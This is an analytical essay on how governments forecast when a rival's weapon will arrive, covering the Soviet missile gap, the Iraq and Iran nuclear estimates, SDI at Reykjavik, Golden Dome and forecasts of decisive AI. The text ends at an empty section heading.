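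| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air force estimate for mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air force estimate for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | None given | None given | None given |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
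| **Found later** | **4** | | **91** | |

The analysts were nearly right about when the first missiles would be ready. In late 1959 they assumed a date of 1 January 1960, and RussianSpaceWeb dates the first launch pad at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, to December 1959. But they expected a large force to follow sooner than it did. In mid-1963 the Soviet Union still had fewer launchers than the lowest number that the February 1960 estimate gave for mid-1961, so that forecast was more than two years early.

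The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was reliable but clumsy. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts saw repeated successful tests and assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely.

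American analysts had some evidence against this. In 1959 a panel of experts noticed that the Soviets had conducted only 15 missile tests since its last meeting, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but still thought they could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that building a force of 500 would have taken up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that someone should have noticed. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, so the analysts did not rule out that the missiles existed.

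In a briefing he drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, whose board wrote the estimates, admitted that the analysts would have preferred not to give numbers. They gave them because the missile was too important to leave out. People who badly need a number can easily treat it as more certain than the evidence behind it.

The estimates fell in 1961 when better evidence arrived. That spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs then showed that many suspected sites held no missiles and others were still under construction. With this evidence, the analysts forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

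### Arming against missiles that did not exist

The Soviet tests of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest, but politicians and generals kept warning that it was behind. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Eisenhower administration, and Soviet deployment was still uncertain after his election in November 1960. Early in 1961 his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no gap, which embarrassed the White House.

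Correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up. The air force had wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, a new American ICBM, and later asked for 2,000. McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, settled on 1,000. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), an interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said that the air force was partly worried about falling behind the navy, which already had missiles for its submarines, a worry that correcting the Soviet figures would not have removed.

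The build-up gave the United States a real lead that it could use in disputes with Moscow, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more missiles. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* notes that American analysts rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones.

### Khrushchev's missiles and Berlin

West Berlin was an enclave inside communist East Germany, where American, British and French troops had been stationed since 1945. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded a peace treaty with Germany that would make West Berlin a "free city", and gave the West six months to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and treat Western occupation rights as ended.

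Zubok's *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (1993) uses Soviet archives to show that Khrushchev was afraid that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and that East Germany might collapse, because its skilled workers were leaving through the open border in Berlin. These fears, more than missiles, led him to issue the Berlin ultimatum. Zubok also thinks that Khrushchev improvised most of it.

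Khrushchev's missile claims made his threat over Berlin look stronger. In February 1959, halfway to his deadline, he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. Years later, he called the original ICBM "only a symbolic counterthreat to the United States", as quoted in Weapons and Warfare.

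Meanwhile, Khrushchev was privately reassuring the Americans. Soon after the ultimatum, a Soviet intelligence officer passed Vice-President Nixon a message that there would be no war over Berlin. Khrushchev wanted a summit and a deal, and Eisenhower received him in the United States in September 1959. Khrushchev postponed the deadline. Eisenhower acknowledged that the situation in Berlin was "abnormal", but the West gave up none of its rights there.

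Western leaders had good reasons to refuse, even if they believed the missiles existed. American analysts expected the danger to be greatest in mid-1961, two years after the first deadline, and the United States had a large bomber force in the meantime. Giving way would also have damaged relations with West Germany, which the Americans saw as a cornerstone of NATO.

Khrushchev renewed the ultimatum when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, just when the analysts had expected him to be strongest. They had estimated in February 1960 that he would have at least 140 launchers by then, but he had four. Two months before the meeting, he had told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over a German treaty. Kennedy refused to give way and called up about 150,000 reservists. In August East Germany closed the border and began building the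 Berlin Wall, which stopped workers from fleeing but left Western troops in the city.

Khrushchev's bluff therefore won him very little. The invitation and Eisenhower's remark came closest to concessions, and he might have got both without any missiles, because the West had to take an ultimatum over Berlin seriously anyway. The early error affected American arms programmes much more clearly than it affected Western terms over Berlin.

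### What changed in October 1961

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts, including his figure of 600 American heavy bombers. Kennedy had read the speech in advance. Gilpatric later said its purpose was to show Moscow that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces.

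Khrushchev had dropped his latest deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech, and building the Wall had already dealt with his most urgent problem, so the speech did not end the ultimatum. Europe also remained in danger after it. The American estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at about 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO countries. Khrushchev was bluffing about having a large missile force that could destroy American cities, but he could certainly have destroyed European ones.

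After October 1961 Khrushchev could gain little by claiming to have more missiles than he did. CIA analysts later described his decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 as an alternative to a crash ICBM programme. Missiles that could reach only Europe from Soviet territory could reach the United States from Cuba. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so it is hard to say how much the exposure of his bluff contributed. If it contributed much, correcting the American overestimate helped bring about a more dangerous crisis than the one over Berlin.

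### How often nuclear forecasts are early

Dramatic errors like the missile gap are easy to remember, so they are a poor guide to how often governments expect a rival's weapon too soon. Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) more systematically compares American intelligence failures across foreign nuclear weapons programmes. In their account, the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. The forecasts that put the Soviet bomb too late are an example of underestimation.

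A more recent forecast also put a rival's weapon too far in the future. Good Authority cites a report that officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea tested a missile with enough range before the end of his first year in office, though the test did not prove that a warhead would survive the flight.

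American assessments may have improved over time, and the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* tests several possible explanations. If so, the error rate of the 1950s is a poor guide to today's, although the reasons for the old errors may persist.

Errors in these forecasts are hard to count. Analysts often estimate how soon a country could build a bomb if it tried. If the country never tries, an estimate that may have been good is easily counted as a forecast that was too early. A forecast can also lead to actions that keep it from coming true. If analysts predict a bomb in three years, and their government responds with sanctions and sabotage that delay it to ten, the forecast will look seven years too early, even though the country would have had a bomb in three years without that interference.

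### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They thought it could have one within several months to a year if it obtained enough weapon-grade material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not think the evidence showed a comprehensive weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

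The shorter estimate made the case for war seem much more urgent. In the earlier illustration, an attack was worthwhile only if the weapon was less than 5.4 years away, so a wait of seven years would have been too long. But in a speech that October, President Bush said Iraq could have a weapon in less than a year if it could produce, buy or steal the uranium. His statement was close to what the agencies had written, but listeners could easily miss the condition about uranium.

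After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than American intelligence had realised. Having been surprised once, many analysts twelve years later took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. Saddam Hussein made this easier to believe by obstructing inspectors for years, partly because he didn't want Iran to know how weak he was.

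The nuclear estimate was one part of the case for war. The Bush administration also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons and links to terrorists, and some officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years. A correct nuclear estimate would have weakened the public case but might not have prevented the invasion.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it warned that Iran was approaching a point of no return. A senior American official told CNN that Iran was "about as close as you can get before building" a bomb. Sherman reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb but had an unprecedented amount of highly enriched uranium.

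These statements are compatible. Israel could look at Iran's capabilities and treat it as almost ready, while American analysts could describe the threat as more distant because Iran's leaders had not ordered a bomb built. Since they never gave that order before the attack, we cannot tell from later events whose estimate was better.

The attacks seem to have delayed an Iranian bomb only slightly. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that American intelligence estimated Iran would need about three to six months to build a bomb before the war of June 2025, and nine months to a year after it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and a truce followed in April. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports that the second war did little further damage to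 the nuclear programme.

The second war began about eight months after the first, shortly before the period in the new estimate would have ended if Iran had started work at once. A delay of a few months only postpones the problem, because a government that fears that Iran will decide to build a bomb can use the same argument for another attack whenever the programme recovers.

Neither Iraq nor Iran was a great power, and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States could attack them without risking the destruction of its own cities, though Iran set off a global energy crisis in 2026 by severely restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. These wars show that a disputed estimate of when a weapon will be ready can help justify an attack on a weaker state, but they are weak evidence that the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival on similar grounds.

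### Bluff, ambiguity, service interests and caution

A bluff about a country's current arsenal is the easiest of these sources of error to correct, because a government can't control everything that others see. Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles, but satellite photographs did not show a large force. A bluff about future production is harder to expose. Penkovsky himself correctly warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

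Photographs help less when a rival is deliberately ambiguous or has not made up its mind. Saddam wanted the United States to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to doubt it, and evidence that convinced one would have convinced the other. Iran's leaders had not given the order to build a weapon, and satellite photographs could not show whether they would. Inspectors can at least detect the first steps after such an order, and helping them do so was one purpose of the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work.

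American estimates of Soviet missile strength were influenced by the interests of the services that made them. The air force, which would get much of the money for new missiles, usually gave the highest figures. The army and the navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. In June 1961 they said the Soviets had only "a few" launchers, which was right. They had no better evidence than the air force, so they may have been right largely because a low number suited their interests.

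Air force intelligence still estimated about 50 launchers in September 1961, after satellite photographs had persuaded the other agencies that there were no more than 25. One of its reasons was that it took the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" as a sign of a substantial missile force. But Khrushchev was bluffing, and his threats were poor evidence of such a force because he would have made them with or without it.

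Worst-case planning is different because it can be deliberate. According to *Watching the Bear*, analysts sometimes leaned towards the most threatening plausible case because they believed an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to buy more protection than it needed. An earlier surprise makes this reasoning more attractive, as the surprise of 1991 did before the invasion of Iraq. The reasoning may be sensible when the only decision is how many missiles to build. But when leaders are deciding whether to attack, an overestimate can cause a war that an accurate forecast would have given them no reason to fight.

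## Bargaining over a weapon that did not arrive: missile defence in space

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over a missile defence system that was never completed, unlike the Soviet missiles that American analysts had feared in 1960, which did eventually appear. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to develop a system that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, was still a research programme when he met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in Reykjavik in October 1986. They came close to a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because they could not agree on where the United States could test parts of the system.

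### What the system had to do

A long-range missile is easiest to find in the first few minutes of its flight, while its engine is burning. A defender who hits it during those minutes destroys all its warheads at once. Afterwards, the warheads coast through space among decoys, and the defender has to tell them apart. To hit a Soviet missile in its first minutes, the United States would have needed weapons in orbit, or orbiting mirrors to redirect a laser beam from the ground. Many early hopes for SDI rested on lasers and particle beams (directed-energy weapons) because a beam can cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly.

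*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) summarised a review of beam weapons that a group of scientists carried out for the American Physical Society. A beam weapon would need enough power to destroy a missile and a beam narrow enough to deliver that power at long range. It would also have to track the missile itself inside its bright exhaust plume, confirm the hit and turn to the next target within seconds or minutes. Weapons in orbit would need a large power supply, perhaps a nuclear reactor, and would have to work after years of disuse and survive an attack.

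The best-developed candidate, a chemical laser, had produced a little over 200 kilowatts and needed at least 100 times as much. Another type, the excimer laser, needed at least 10,000 times more energy in each pulse. Engineers would have had to improve power and beam quality together, because a more powerful laser is of little use if its beam spreads. The Soviet Union could also have added decoys or attacked the satellites, which Bloembergen and colleagues thought might be easier and cheaper than building the defence.

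### How soon anyone expected it

The group estimated that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether directed-energy weapons could be effective and survive an attack. Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) debated whether this estimate was too pessimistic in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study*.

A Soviet commission had reached a similar view earlier. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses a Soviet defence official's papers to reconstruct Moscow's response. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Soviet defence industry asked a commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons. The commission thought nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

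American officials were more optimistic, as the table shows, but the forecasts refer to different milestones.

| Forecaster | Date | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| Velikhov's commission, after March 1983 | About 2000 at the earliest | Deployed prototypes of directed-energy weapons |
| SDI's managers, mid-1980s | Early 1990s | A decision on whether to develop a system |
| Reagan, 11 October 1986 | Before 1996 | Not specified |
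| Reagan, 12 October 1986 | About 1996 | Deploying defences in space |
| Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary, 1987 | Mid-1990s | A first stage, using interceptors that collide with missiles |
| American Physical Society, April 1987 | 1997 at the earliest | Knowing enough to judge directed-energy weapons |

Weinberger's date does not strictly contradict the physicists' date, because they did not review the kind of interceptor he wanted to deploy first. But both official deployment dates passed without a deployment. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993. The United States later built a much smaller defence, with 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California. It has never deployed interceptors or laser weapons in orbit to shoot down missiles.

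### Two days in Reykjavik

American and Soviet notetakers each recorded the talks. According to the National Security Archive (2006), which published the two records together, they differ in wording and detail but do not directly contradict each other.

Gorbachev arrived with larger offers than the Americans had expected. He proposed halving both countries' strategic weapons (long-range missiles and bombers), including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington. He also offered to remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French ones. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and to keep research on space defences in the laboratory. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, called it the best Soviet proposal in 25 years, according to the notes to the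 State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October.

That afternoon Reagan proposed a limit of 6,000 warheads for each side, with 4,500 on ballistic missiles and 1,500 on air-launched cruise missiles. He accepted a Soviet ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers. Gorbachev preferred to halve every category and avoid years of argument over smaller limits. Their experts worked through the night and largely agreed on an outline for the cuts.

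The next morning they agreed on limits for medium-range missiles too. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records Gorbachev's offer to keep only 100 warheads in Soviet Asia, with the United States allowed 100 on its own territory. Reagan accepted. But Gorbachev insisted that his proposals were a package, so none of these cuts would take effect without an agreement on the ABM Treaty.

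The final session began at about 3:25 that afternoon. The table compares the Soviet draft with the last American draft. It uses the American record, the State Department's *Cold War* (1986).

| | Soviet draft | Last American draft |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic weapons | The same |
| Next five years | Eliminate all remaining strategic weapons | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
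| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Tests during the ten years | No tests of defence components in space; research and testing only in laboratories | Whatever the treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

The two leaders dealt with the second row almost casually. Gorbachev objected that the American draft would leave bombers in place. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, said, "Let's do it." The last row did not block agreement either, since Gorbachev had told Shultz that after ten years both sides could exercise all sorts of rights.

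Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on testing. Their governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty allowed for new technologies, so the American wording would have let Washington apply its own, looser reading. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said they had. Gorbachev offered to let the laboratories build prototypes, but Reagan answered that researchers must eventually test their work outdoors. Reagan asked him to accept the American text as a personal favour, but Gorbachev refused, saying it was a matter of principle.

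Gorbachev's last offer may have been slightly narrower than his earlier demand. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), he said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space, which might have allowed outdoor tests on Earth. In the American record, however, he followed a similar offer by repeating the draft sentence about laboratories. The meeting ended without either man exploring the difference between a ban on tests in space and the laboratory limit.

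### What the leaders believed about the date

Reagan was inconsistent about when the system would be ready. On 11 October he said that progress had been so good that the United States did not need ten years. The next day, trying to reassure Gorbachev, he said that it could not deploy defences in space for ten years or so, and that it might never build them because they might be too expensive. The first statement put the date too early if he meant a working defence in space. The ten-year estimate was also too early if he meant that the defences would be ready by then, but it was true if he meant that they would take at least that long.

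Gorbachev told Reagan on the first day that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, because it could respond by other means. He expected that the United States could deploy only parts of the system within ten years. Yet in the final session he said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the United States test in space and be ready to deploy by the end of the ten years. He seems to have thought that the tests could make an important difference in that time, more than his own experts' forecast for lasers would suggest.

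Some of Gorbachev's reasons for resisting the tests did not depend on when the weapons would be ready. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders could not easily resist pressure from their defence industry to match SDI. In July 1985 they had approved a large set of research programmes on missile defence and weapons in space. American tests would have strengthened the industry's case for spending more, even if the American weapons never worked. Gorbachev also had to persuade his colleagues and allies to disarm while the United States was visibly preparing a new kind of weapon.

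While Gorbachev was asking Reagan to keep weapons research out of space, Soviet engineers were finishing Skif-DM, a spacecraft meant to test targeting equipment for a future laser weapon. The Soviet government cancelled the weapons experiments in February 1987, probably because they would have embarrassed its negotiators. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error.

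Reagan tried to ease Soviet fears by promising to share the technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him and pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union milk factories. Reagan's promise raised the commitment problem again, because a later president could have kept the technology secret.

### What ten years in the laboratory would have cost

In hindsight, the United States would have lost little military protection by accepting the limit. Both drafts ruled out deployment until 1996, so the dispute was only about how ready the United States would be by then. Much of the remaining work on directed-energy weapons was on power and beam quality, and scientists could have done a good deal of it indoors.

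The limit's effect on the programme would have depended on what counted as a laboratory. The Americans were already using a large chemical laser at White Sands, an outdoor test range in New Mexico, and the leaders never discussed whether such a site would count. The limit would probably have delayed lasers less than interceptors and sensors, which were closer to use and needed flight tests. Congress might also have been less willing to fund a programme without visible results.

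The further away a weapon is, the smaller the loss from delaying it. Suppose the limit would have postponed the weapon by five years, with the same discount factor as before (0.9). If the weapon would otherwise have been ready in ten years, the president would lose about 1.4 times the yearly benefit of having it. If it was 40 years away, the loss would be only about 0.06 times the yearly benefit. A president who expected the weapon in ten years when it was really 40 years away would therefore overestimate the loss more than twentyfold.

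But Reagan gave a reason unrelated to this calculation. He had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and he told Gorbachev that accepting the word "laboratory" would hurt him badly at home. He might have refused even if he had known the true date. He later wrote in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviet package focused on "killing" SDI. *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reports that Gorbachev publicly denied asking him to stop the programme.

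The Soviet position softened within weeks, although nothing important about the technology had changed. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. The National Security Archive concludes that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms. This slightly overstates the shift, because the ban on tests in space remained. Still, the change suggests that the earlier demand to confine tests to laboratories was not based on a careful estimate of when SDI would be ready. In November Shultz refused to discuss the new Soviet proposals on what the treaty allowed, and the Iran-Contra scandal soon weakened Reagan's presidency.

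Even with a deal on testing, the two sides might not have abolished missiles or nuclear weapons. The American military chiefs opposed giving up ballistic missiles without large increases in spending on conventional forces. American visitors later told Soviet officials that Congress would never have ratified the agreement, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The American misjudgement of the date probably did less harm than the drafts suggest, because the most ambitious parts of the deal faced so much opposition.

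### Why Moscow untied the package

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for signing a treaty on medium-range missiles. Earlier that month, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly argued for a similar change at a forum in Moscow. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Gorbachev had released him from internal exile two months before the forum. Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940. He thought an attacker could always overcome it at a lower cost. He therefore argued that the Soviet Union could agree to deep cuts without waiting for limits on SDI, and he expected the cuts to weaken American support for the programme.

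Sakharov's influence on the decision is hard to judge. He does not appear in the notes of the Politburo meeting of 26 February (*On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, National Security Archive, 1987). Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested separating the medium-range missiles from the package to get a partial agreement. Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, said that cutting them would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences. Gorbachev objected at first that the Soviet Union needed these missiles to delay SDI. But he also said that removing them would change nothing militarily, since a war with Britain or France was impossible. He wanted to make up for the bad impression the Soviet Union had made by resuming nuclear tests, and he ended the discussion by saying that they should untie the package. He announced the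 change two days later.

Technical advice made this concession easier. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo had asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American defence. The engineers proposed missiles with a shorter boost phase, better decoys and weapons to attack American satellites. They also studied fitting a heavy missile with eight separate second stages, so that it would become eight targets soon after launch. Podvig thinks these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts. But the engineers did not present the full programmes until July 1987, five months after Gorbachev untied the package, so the plans probably did more to sustain his decision than to prompt it.

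Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those carrying the 100 warheads that Reagan had been willing at Reykjavik to let the Soviet Union keep in Asia. The Soviet Union also gave up the Oka, a newer short-range missile. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* counts it among the Soviet military's most advanced systems.

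### Did SDI win concessions or delay them?

People who credit SDI with winning concessions can cite the INF Treaty. Reagan refused to limit the programme, and 14 months later he got a better deal on medium-range missiles than the one he had accepted at Reykjavik. SDI may also have made Gorbachev more eager to negotiate. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, agrees in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the programme never produced a true Star Wars system, but believes it played some part in ending the Cold War. He knew the programme well but also had a stake in its reputation.

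Podvig concludes that SDI mostly hindered arms control. When the Soviet Union returned to arms talks after walking out in 1983, it had not changed its main positions, and he finds no sign that it ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI. It was prepared to postpone its own cuts until Washington reconsidered SDI. He also finds no evidence that responding to SDI put much extra strain on the Soviet economy; most of the expensive projects had begun earlier, and most of the new ones were never built.

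Podvig's claim about trading seems too strong for Reykjavik, where Gorbachev explicitly made deep cuts conditional on limits on SDI testing. He wanted the cuts for their own sake, but SDI still gave Reagan something to trade. Reagan did not trade it, and Gorbachev made his concession on medium-range missiles only after he had stopped demanding limits on SDI in return. That timing fits Podvig's account better than the idea that fear of SDI forced Gorbachev to give way.

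The programme therefore probably delayed the INF Treaty by several months. It may have delayed strategic cuts for longer, as the two countries did not sign a treaty on strategic weapons until July 1991. That treaty's main limits, 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, were the totals Reagan had supported in 1986. But missile defence was not a major issue in the later stages of those talks, so SDI can't have caused the whole delay.

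### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new defence of the United States against missiles of every kind, including any launched by Russia or China. The plan, now called Golden Dome, again includes interceptors in space. As with SDI, when it will be ready depends on what officials mean by "ready".

According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants to connect mostly existing equipment by 2028 to deter a limited attack by a smaller state or a strike meant to kill America's leaders. He plans a second stage for 2035, which would add technology that isn't ready yet, including directed-energy weapons. Guetlein could meet the 2028 date and still be far from the defence that Trump ordered.

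The cost estimates differ for the same reason. Guetlein expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 70 percent of that, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Even at that cost, the CBO did not expect the system to fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

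Guetlein called the higher estimates false because they did not describe what he was building. *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes David Mosher, who leads the CBO's work on national security, as saying that he knew nothing about what the Pentagon was actually building. Mosher had based his estimate on the president's order, and the programme's office had refused to meet his staff.

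A lack of funding could also delay the programme. Congress had provided roughly $23 billion by April 2026, and Trump asked for $18 billion more for the next fiscal year. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

Russia and China objected early, calling the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. China later urged the United States to abandon it. That September President Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that putting American interceptors in space could undo that effort. In a report, the Congressional Research Service asked how the two countries might respond to the shield and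 what it could mean for arms control.

A country's rivals have reason to respond to a planned missile defence before they know whether it will work, because new missiles take years to develop. The Soviet Union did so in 1987, when its engineers began work on Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to evade an American defence. They tested the glider in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, eleven years after the Strategic Defense Initiative had ended. Manoeuvrable weapons of this general kind are now one of the main reasons given for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence.

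## What governments believe about when decisive AI will arrive

Missile defence in space had one main purpose, so anyone could see in 1996 that it was not ready. It is harder to tell when AI is ready, because AI has many purposes and companies release stronger models every few months. Before a government can estimate when AI will be decisive, it has to say what the AI must be able to do, who must be using it and how far behind the rival must be.

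### Four milestones and the gaps between them

Forecasters who name the same year for the arrival of advanced AI often mean different points in a sequence. The first is a capability milestone, when AI can do some kind of work as well as people. Later, AI might do most of the research that produces better AI. Armed forces might adopt it, and one country might gain a decisive advantage, meaning that it could impose its terms on a rival.

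Automated AI research could soon follow capable models, because much of AI research is writing software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) think the early stages of this automation may already be visible, since coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. They quote two researchers who expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody slows it down.

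Military adoption will probably take longer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives several reasons. Fearon, whose 1995 article explained the commitment problem, points out that even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured and requires thousands of decisions about production and training. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also expects bureaucracy to slow armed forces, but thinks competition will make delay intolerable.

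A decisive advantage depends more on how far one country leads another than on when it reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States would gain little by getting there a week before China. If China always stayed six months behind, the date the United States got there might hardly matter. But if technology were advancing at ten times its normal speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary progress. Whether the leader could use such a lead depends on how quickly its military adopts the technology. If adoption takes three years, the rival may have the same models long before the leader has deployed anything built with them.

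AI therefore has readiness dates for particular uses, but probably no single date for all of them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The table compares forecasts reported by Rendall and colleagues, Kreps and colleagues, and TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*.

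| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What it referred to | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, author, 1993 | Within 30 years | The means to create superhuman intelligence | Disputed, probably early |
| 2,778 AI experts, 2023 | 50 percent chance by 2047 | AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks | Undecided |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2025 | Before January 2029 | The first AGI | Undecided |
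| Brundage, 2025 | End of 2025 | AI "likely" superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics | Early |
| Brundage, 2025 | End of 2027 | AI that does almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | Undecided |
| Mueller, 2025 | Not before the 2030s | AGI that can also improve itself | Undecided |
| Kreps, 2025 | 15 to 30 years | AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields | Undecided |

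The date Brundage predicted for coding and mathematics was too early. At the end of 2025, the best models still did worse than experts at many tasks in these fields, but they improved so fast in 2026 that his error looks closer to a year than a decade. Vinge's forecast is harder to judge because he predicted only that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. People may never agree on when even AGI arrived, since a few researchers say it is already here.

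Other forecasts seem to have put the date too late. According to Rendall and colleagues, estimates of the time left until AGI have shortened quickly, and many people now expect it within a decade. An unbiased forecaster should move a date later about as often as earlier, so a run of earlier dates suggests that the old ones were too late. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts all react to the same few breakthroughs.

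Washington has also underestimated how quickly a rival would advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best and said it had cost far less to build. Many people in Washington had assumed that the United States had a comfortable lead, and TIME reports that the release overturned that assumption.

Brundage and Mueller disagree about more than definitions, and one of them will almost certainly be wrong. Mueller sets a high standard by requiring AGI to improve itself without human help. But Brundage expects AI to meet almost any reasonable definition of AGI by the end of 2027, at least for work on a computer, unless people make significant efforts to prevent it.

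In the earlier illustration, a state attacks if it expects its rival to have the technology within 5.4 years. Brundage's date is well within that threshold. The experts give a 50 percent chance by 2047, which, if the chance is the same each year, implies a yearly chance of slightly under 3 percent and an expected wait of 35 years, far beyond the threshold. It also implies a 13 percent chance of arrival within the first five years, so even a government that accepts the experts' forecast should prepare for the technology to arrive early.

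### What officials in Washington expect

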